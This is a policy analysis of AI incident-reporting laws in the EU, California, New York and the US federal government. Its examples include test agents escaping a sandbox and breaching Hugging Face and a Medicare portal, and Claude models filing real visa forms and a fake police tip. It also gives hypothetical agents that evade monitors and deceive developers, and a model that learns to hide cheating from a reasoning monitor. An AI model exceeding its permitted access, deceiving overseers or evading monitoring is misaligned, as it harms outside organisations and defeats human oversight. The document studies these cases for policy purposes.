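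## Incident reporting laws in the European Union and American states

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require companies to report some AI failures to a public authority. In the first three, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the failure, so the laws can shorten notification time but not detection time. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach it had found. A 15-day limit like California's would have cut that by 14 days, and a 72-hour limit like New York's by 26. However, the report would have gone to an American state office. None of the duties described below requires a developer to warn the organisation its system has harmed.

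### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, which are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "serious incident". The duty in Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by their use in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. It might not cover the health insurer from the first section, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not claims handling.

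DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because most of these systems advise people who then act. Companies have complained that other words, such as "irreversible", are vague. Most systems were working again within days of the CrowdStrike outage, so a similar outage caused by an AI system might not count as an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, even if it led to many cancelled flights, though it would count as an incident if a patient died.

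Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider (the EU's term for a system's developer) must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. If a patient dies on 1 March and the provider hears of it on 5 March, it must report by 15 March, or sooner if it suspects before then that its system caused the death. The first report may be incomplete.

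The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It can still act quickly if it saves a copy of the faulty version before replacing it. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

Article 73 of the AI Act narrows its reporting duty for some industries that already had reporting rules. Medical device providers report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, and they report deaths and injuries under the medical device rules. The same limit applies to other listed high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law.

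### In force, with little to apply to

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the regulation from a larger package so that the delay would take effect before the original date of 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026.

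The reporting duty in Article 73 probably covers almost nothing yet, because it applies to providers of high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool sold since 2025 and never redesigned could therefore stay outside Article 73 indefinitely. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. Providers can still report incidents voluntarily.

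The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, reports go to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. Reports on systems built into very large online platforms also go to the AI Office. Exceptions include medical devices, critical infrastructure and banks.

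Providers also lack final guidance. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, with comments due by 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but at the end of May the Commission's page still had only the draft.

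### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as those behind the leading chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

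"Without undue delay" is not a number. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies may choose to sign, supplies deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, though Meta still has to comply with Article 55 itself. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the limits in the reporting template for these models:

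- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and cyberattacks
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The company then updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day category has no equivalent in Article 73 and fits the breaches of 2026 better than any other. Article 55 may not cover a model still under test, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, was already on sale, but coverage is less clear for a prototype that its developer never releases.

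### One entry point or twenty-seven

One AI failure can require several reports. If it exposes personal data and disrupts an electricity company, the affected organisations and suppliers may have to report to data protection, cybersecurity and AI authorities, each with its own form and deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single EU portal for reporting cyber incidents. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the six regimes the portal would serve, which include the data protection, network security and financial resilience rules but not the AI Act.

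Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states objected to a portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, citing its complexity and the risk to national security. The security concern is reasonable, because a database of every unrepaired weakness in Europe would attract attackers. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes this position as a national entry point in each country plus an ENISA information point. In an earlier Council draft, the information point was a public website that explained when, where and how to report and directed visitors to national forms.

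Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and CENTR, an association of internet domain registries, found Parliament inclined to keep the EU portal. National entry points would help a company that operates in one country, but a company whose model fails in all 27 member states would still have to deal with many of them. Neither version would take reports under the AI Act unless legislators add that law.

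### California's four kinds of incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting duty covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer that also has annual revenue above $500 million counts as a "large" one and has more duties. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

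1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
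4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymous annual summary from 2027. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

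The office that receives incident reports under SB 53 lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer for breaking the law, but not for having an incident. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million.

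Earlier drafts of California's AI safety law were stronger. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists provisions that the bill's supporters gave up in response to opposition, including independent audits from 2030 and a lower revenue threshold of $100 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* adds that legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited a provision on hacking to cases of physical harm.

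### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

At an Assembly committee hearing on the breach on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI notified the authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) by GovAI, an AI policy research institute.

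Snow's reading is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth kind requires neither, so it is less clear whether Snow is right there. The law excludes only safety tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the exclusion covers it. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the state would still have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state gave its view 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report and the outside researchers described the agents' misrepresentations, so it could reasonably reconsider.

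A report would have added little in this case anyway. OpenAI announced that it was responsible two weeks before a 15-day limit would have expired, and the short form would not have required it to mention the alerts it received before the break-in.

Incidents that nobody announces are the larger concern. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". With a threshold this high, a developer's silence could mean that nothing happened, that an incident fell below the threshold, or that the developer broke the law.

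Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach, though he has an interest in this account. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. Audits might have found OpenAI's weak monitoring, but a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that grew between May and July. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened.

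### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and it uses the same definition of incidents and the same $500 million revenue threshold. The main differences are that large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and that a new state office, DIGIT, monitors incidents and oversees the law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the 2025 bill.

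Compared with California's 15-day deadline, a 72-hour deadline forces a company to report before it understands the cause. Early reporting helps if officials treat the first report as a warning and expect corrections. If they instead treat each correction as evidence of an earlier false statement, companies will have lawyers write first reports that contain very little information.

Illinois followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes both states' laws as inspired by SB 53. No federal law imposes a comparable duty, though federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026.

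Critics of these laws object to basing the duty to report on a model's size. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York should consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. A small model that controls a company's payments can do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They add that the developer of a downloadable model can't see what happens on other people's computers, so a duty that falls only on the developer will miss those incidents. This is a sound objection to relying on the state laws alone, but a threshold based on computing power has the advantage that a company knows before an incident whether the law applies to it.

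### The duties compared

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 with the Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Nearly the same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
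| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New state office, DIGIT |
| Internal testing | Only tests in real-world conditions | Probably, if the model is on the EU market | Yes, if the incident meets the trigger | As in California |
| Near misses | No | No | Only some deception of the developer | As in California |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
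| Maximum penalty | Set by each country; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office is in charge | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The percentages refer to worldwide turnover, and the higher of the two amounts applies to large companies.

### Three invented events

Suppose an emergency department in Lyon uses an AI tool to rank patients by urgency. The tool gives a woman with sepsis a low rank, and she dies in the waiting room. Emergency triage is on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the tool is probably also a medical device. If so, the manufacturer must report the death under the medical device rules within ten days. It would use the AI Act's procedure only for a breach of fundamental rights, for example if the tool consistently gave lower ranks to patients of one ethnic group. If the tool were not a medical device, Article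 73 of the AI Act would set the same ten-day limit, once the postponed rules apply. In California or New York, the death would not be a critical safety incident, because the developer did not lose control of a frontier model, and the manufacturer would report it to the FDA.

Reporting under these laws depends on someone suspecting the AI tool. Hospital staff who see only a missed case of sepsis have no reason to contact the manufacturer.

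In a hypothetical case, a developer in San Francisco is testing an agent on hacking tasks when the agent leaves the test environment, enters the network of a Dutch parts supplier and copies customer records. The cleanup costs the supplier €3 million. Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply, because the agent is not a high-risk system. Under the Code of Practice, the developer should tell the AI Office within five days of learning of the breach, at least if the model is already on sale in the EU. In California and New York, the event falls below the reporting threshold unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The supplier must inform its own data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. If it never notices the intrusion, it relies on the AI Office to pass on the warning, and the Code sets no deadline for that.

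In a near miss at the same company, an agent doing an ordinary office task gets around the program that monitors it and hides this from the engineers. One of them notices and stops it before it contacts anyone outside. No EU duty applies, because nothing "led to" harm. California and New York may well require a report, because the fourth kind of incident needs no injury and the agent was not being tested for deception. So the European laws cover the breach but not this near miss, and the American laws may do the opposite. If the agent had left its permitted network without deceiving anyone, the developer would not have to report it to anyone.

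### GovAI's seven changes and their costs

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 did not come from mandatory reports. According to GovAI, it came from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and developers that chose to speak. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes seven changes to the EU and state rules:

1. Include near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause in training, testing and internal use.
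3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second change offers the most benefit relative to its burden. The agents that breached Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were in tests or training, so a rule that covers only released products would have missed both breaches. Requiring reports only when an agent has reached someone else's system would keep the number of extra reports small. Keeping data and tracing agents are also fairly cheap, because developers need logs for their own investigations. Both measures would help a victim like Hugging Face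 learn sooner whose agents had attacked it.

Most of the burden of incident reporting comes from near misses. Suppose five developers each run 100,000 test sessions a day, and an agent breaks some rule in one session in 1,000. That is 500 events a day, or about 182,500 a year. If an official needs an hour to read each report, the state needs nearly 100 full-time readers, and the few reports that matter will be hard to find among the rest. If developers report only the cases in which an agent got out of its permitted network, and those are one in 1,000 of these events, about 180 reports arrive each year, and one analyst could spend a day on each. The proposal therefore depends on the reporting threshold, and the right threshold will change as models do.

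*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. That combination would suit near misses, with a legal duty to report escapes and deception of the developer, and a voluntary channel for all other near misses. Experience in aviation suggests that voluntary reporting works only if reporters feel safe, which is the argument for the sixth change.

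A rule requiring developers to report near misses would probably have helped in 2026, though less than one might expect. A report on the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May could have alerted the state and, through it, other developers. Writing the report might also have forced someone at OpenAI to connect the warning signs in time. But an official probably would not have recognised the danger from a short form.

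Independent investigations are slow and expensive, and few people have the skills to conduct them. Requiring one for every serious cyber incident would quickly overwhelm these investigators, so "sufficiently serious" needs a strict definition, perhaps one that covers only a few cases a year. The expense is justified in those cases, since the voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face breach could not examine the decisions of OpenAI's staff. Investigators would also have to account for what Matias and Zhang call models' incentive to mislead them.

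Secrecy makes the seventh change harder, because a report may describe an unrepaired flaw in widely used software or a developer's unpublished methods. California keeps reports confidential, which encourages candour but leaves other developers to repeat the mistake. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, wants timely information to reach "the right sets of actors", according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. This could mean a private channel among companies, which would spread technical fixes quickly but leave out the public and smaller developers. The authority could instead withhold the details until the flaw is repaired and then publish a short account of the cause, much as aviation alerts leave out the pilot's name.

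A developer whose AI agent causes harm in several places may soon have to report it to the EU's AI Office, California and New York, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable incident. Governments could reduce this duplication by accepting one form and sending copies to each other. California's SB 53 already lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if one is adopted.

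Ziosi and her co-authors write that SB 53 exists to produce evidence about AI's risks, so that legislators neither act too early on guesses nor wait too long. They conclude that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how to sort it. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help. Producing that evidence is the most useful standard for judging these laws, and by that standard a threshold that left out the best-documented AI incident of the year is too high.

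GovAI's seven headings leave out one inexpensive rule. It would require a developer that discovers its agent has entered another organisation's system to tell that organisation directly within two or three days, even if the developer has not yet worked out the cause.

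## Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures and the US federal reporting process

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unrequested actions on live websites, including some run by US government agencies. The direct harm was slight, but the disclosure became the first test of the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force President Trump had set up five days earlier. The task force demanded immediate reports from AI companies. In November it recommended that regulators be more lenient with companies so that more of them would report.

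### Twenty visa forms and a false murder tip

In one test, an unreleased Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News), citing Axios, dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. If someone had noticed the May application, Anthropic could have prevented the other 19.

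On 18 July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model sent the police a made-up tip from a supposed witness. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police website flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

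In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that Anthropic thought Claude had been producing example content and did not intend to deceive, though it might revise this view. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic stopped the test and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

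The police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems, but they called the delay "unacceptable". They also said that although their own filter had limited the impact, it was no less serious that an AI system had posed as a witness.

Anthropic's assessment describes the damage fairly, but the damage stayed small because the recipients' systems rejected what the models sent, which Anthropic did not control. The recipients also could not have seen the pattern. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks on the web and wrongly submit a form in one task out of 1,000. The 100 false submissions might go to 100 different organisations, each of which would see one odd form that looks like spam. Only the developer could find out that the forms had a common source.

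### A demand with no stated penalty

The federal government reacted quickly. The dates below come from Hoefer, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October | Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gives it 120 days to make recommendations |
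| 9 October | The task force tells AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm |
| 15 October | The task force puts Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process |
| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish voluntary guidance on incidents in training and testing |
| 17 October | Clayton says in a television interview that developers are responsible for what their products do |
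| 12 November | The task force discusses reporting standards and legal relief for companies |

In its statement of 9 October, the task force called reporting a national security duty, said it expected companies to cooperate with federal and state police, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports or weak repairs, according to RMF24. But the statement named no penalty, and UA.News points out that it did not explain how anyone would check compliance. The demand therefore relied on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House. Anthropic probably wanted this strongly, since it filed for a stock market listing that month.

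"Immediately" also has two possible meanings. If the duty starts when a company discovers an incident, it would have shortened the 81-day delay in Philadelphia by at most nine days. The other 72 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and a company can shorten that period only by monitoring its tests better.

Asked in his interview about AI products that hack websites, Clayton said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He added that the task force had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems, and that it was considering mandatory reporting.

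Michael's reporting process covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Four weeks after taking the job, he told the task force he had made progress on national standards for developers' reports, according to an administration spokesperson quoted by CNA.

### Why ordinary incident response falls short

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal government's manual on responding to cyber incidents, had already begun looking for gaps in it. At a workshop in May, more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed how to handle AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the findings, which NIST published as Internal Report 8621.

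Participants pointed out that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. In the health insurer example from the first section, a faulty update makes the model refuse valid claims, and there is no intruder to remove or stolen password to cancel. A security team following its usual checklist would find nothing wrong with the computer and might close the case while the refusals continued.

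Participants also warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may develop faster than people can respond. They said responders need to see what deployed systems are doing, get useful evidence, and know which supplier is responsible for what. This is hard when one company builds the model, another builds the agent around it, and a third runs the computers. The Hugging Face investigation needed evidence from all the companies involved.

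NIST plans to revise its manual, possibly in two parts. The first would cover cyber incidents that involve AI, and the second misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. It also plans to review its advice on logs and set up a community of practitioners to exchange lessons and run exercises. Until the revised manual is published, organisations that have an incident will have to adapt the existing one themselves.

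### Control incidents and cyber incidents

NIST addressed agents in training and testing ahead of the revision. Its *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices. The title uses "super intelligence" because Trump has ordered federal agencies to use that term for AI.

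The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to, and that compromises a policy, control or security measure the operator imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge. The policy may be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses.

A cyber incident targets an information system, while a control incident originates in an AI system, and one event can be both. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page has not caused a control incident by this definition. The table applies the two definitions to real and invented events.

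| Event | Control incident? | Cyber incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A Claude model submits real visa forms during a test | Yes, if the action counts as significant | Probably not |
| An agent makes a payment its operator did not authorise | Yes, if the action counts as significant | Not necessarily |
| Hidden instructions on a web page make an agent send out customer files | No | Yes |
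| A criminal orders an agent to break into a hospital's network | No | Yes |

The false police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had not forbidden the model from submitting forms, but an instruction to practise on web pages surely implies that the model shouldn't mislead the police, so the tip broke an implicit policy. Whether it was "significant" depends on whether one counts the harm it did or the harm it could have done if a detective had read it. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, and until they publish some, companies will decide for themselves which incidents are significant.

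These definitions are hard for responders to apply because they depend on the cause, which responders often learn last. Hugging Face believed for a week that people were behind its attack. A company with separate plans for the two kinds of incident should start with the steps common to both, such as cutting off access and saving logs, and classify the event afterwards.

### Evidence, notice and restart

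The guidance covers much more than federal reporting, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten practices. The agencies want companies to keep the model, saved copies from its training, the test environment and the logs as evidence, including records of actions that the agent tried and a safeguard blocked. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough for investigators to reconstruct the agent's actions and written reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and any AI used to check them should come from a different model family, which would reduce the risk that it shares the blind spots of the model under investigation. Companies should also check whether similar agents did the same thing, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, when its search turned up the Medicare breach.

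Keeping all this may conflict with privacy rules and a company's schedules for deleting data. A log of an agent's work on the web, for example, may contain personal information about many people unconnected to the failure. The lawyers' summary advises companies to reconcile these requirements before an incident occurs.

Companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it only passed through, as OpenAI said it was doing after the Hugging Face breach. The company that caused the incident should also give the victims' response teams timelines and transcripts, because the victims' own logs may record only part of what the agent opened or changed. The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report that a company's agent has reached them.

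Before an agent resumes work, its operator should rebuild the system from copies known to be sound and confirm that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work. A useful test is to replay the recorded incident and check whether the strengthened controls catch it. Passing this test is a minimum, since engineers who have studied an incident can easily catch it again. Even if the controls also catch all of 100 varied versions, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, by the rule from the first section.

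Someone must then record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and the company should write an after-action report. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want senior leaders to approve the level of risk before training, testing or use resumes. This would address a weakness in how OpenAI responded in July, when staff resumed tests after repairing one flaw and agents regained internet access within hours.

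For incidents during training, the agencies also advise companies to practise what they call training-safe recovery, which means designing the repair so that it neither rewards the original behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning and engineers penalise the model for writing down such plans, the model may learn to cheat without writing them down, and the monitor will stop finding anything.

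After making any reports that the law requires, companies may voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with the NSA and with a NIST centre called CAISSI. The agencies ask them to explain what the agent compromised and why it acted as it did. CAISSI may struggle to use these reports. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre with no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will lead the centre to soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. Companies will learn from each other's reports only if CAISSI publishes its findings from them.

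### What about the victims and deployers?

The guidance is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the victims of the 2026 incidents were doing neither when the agents reached them. Its author is a founder of Mitiga, a security company that stands to gain if more businesses prepare for such incidents. He counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, but by his own tally the true number is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

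He also objects to the exclusion of agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions. A business that uses an agent for e-mail is probably more likely to face this problem than an agent's escape from a laboratory. The agencies excluded these cases because the existing cyber manual covers attacks and the cause of the failure is different. But a deployer who finds that an agent has sent out confidential files won't know at first which kind of failure it was, and needs one set of instructions for both.

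The author advises organisations to keep logs of their own systems long enough to investigate late warnings, because notice of the Medicare breach took 84 days by his count. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no logs to compare with OpenAI's account. He also advises them to store the logs where no agent can alter them, and to treat an agent's description of its own actions as a claim to verify.

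The objection is partly unfair to the agencies, who included notice to victims and wrote that the practices may also apply to deployers. But a victim can do little with most of the ten practices. A hospital, for example, can't preserve a model it has never had access to. A short companion guide for victims could list which developers to contact and what records to request, and explain how to check the replies.

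### From warning to relief

On 12 November the task force met at the White House and changed its approach. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that task force officials had recommended that agencies ease their liability policies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting in Arabic, gives more detail. An unnamed administration official told Bloomberg that the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and might extend this. The reasoning was that agencies' standards for taking action may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing important information.

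Reports differ on who would benefit from liability relief. Bloomberg reports that the aim is to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. CNA reports that the task force discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, writes that regulators should hold back from enforcement against companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. By the last two accounts, the relief would help an organisation like Hugging Face more than a developer like OpenAI.

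Agencies could follow the recommendation by choosing not to bring cases, but it is not a law and would not stop customers from suing or states from enforcing their own rules. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson attended the meeting and sits on the task force. Weeks earlier, his agency had laid the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over product safety, so its next steps will be the best early sign of whether the recommendation has any effect.

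### The case for a safe harbour

The argument for a safe harbour, or legal protection for prompt and candid reports, has four premises:

1. Authorities and victims need information that only the company has.
2. A candid report exposes the company to legal action.
3. Companies therefore report less, or later, than they would with protection.
4. The extra reports do more good than the lost threat of punishment does harm.

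The 2026 incidents support the claim that companies hold information nobody else has. Services Australia didn't know that an agent had entered its portal, and the Philadelphia police had filed the false tip as spam. Hugging Face did detect its own breach, and outside researchers discovered some others, but authorities can't count on such discoveries.

Reporting also carries legal risk. Hoefer notes that a useful report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Lawyers writing in National Law Review already advise companies to consider having counsel direct their investigations and after-action reports, because communications with a lawyer can often be kept out of court. This protects the company, but it also gives lawyers a say over how frank the report is.

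It is less certain that fear of legal action explains the delays. Anthropic disclosed its incidents in October without any promised protection. In Philadelphia, only nine of the 81 days came after Anthropic knew about the tip, and in the Medicare case only 29 of 83. Protection could not have directly shortened the time before that, though it might do so indirectly, because a company that fears what it may find has less reason to search its old records. Aviation offers better evidence that protection encourages reporting, since pilots began to report only once they could do so to NASA with some immunity.

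The main objection to the argument is that a safe harbour may shield negligence. A company has less reason to pay for monitoring if it can leave its monitors off, let an agent into someone's network and escape punishment by filing a report. Whether this happens depends on how the protection works, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a careless company faces a $10 million penalty if regulators learn of an incident, and regulators discover one in five concealed incidents. Concealing an incident costs the company $2 million on average and reporting it costs $10 million, so the company stays quiet. A safe harbour that cuts the penalty for reported incidents to $1 million makes reporting cheaper than concealment. But the company now expects to pay $1 million per incident instead of $2 million, so the critics are right that this version of the safe harbour gives it less reason to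 be careful.

Now suppose the penalty for a company that reports an incident is $5 million, and the penalty for concealment rises to $50 million. Concealing an incident costs $10 million on average, so the company reports. It also pays more than twice what it expected to pay at the start, which gives it more reason to prevent incidents. A legislature can therefore encourage both reporting and prevention if it punishes concealment heavily enough.

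This depends on the chance of discovery. If regulators find only one concealed incident in 50, the expected penalty for silence falls from $50 million to $1 million, and the company keeps quiet again. If companies that report still face a $5 million penalty, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $250 million to make reporting worthwhile. Generous protection therefore makes most sense for incidents that nobody outside the company could notice, such as an agent's escape within a developer's own network, and less sense for attacks that a company's customers can see. If Geller's account is right, the November recommendation offers relief to companies whose customers can see the attack, where the argument for it is weaker.

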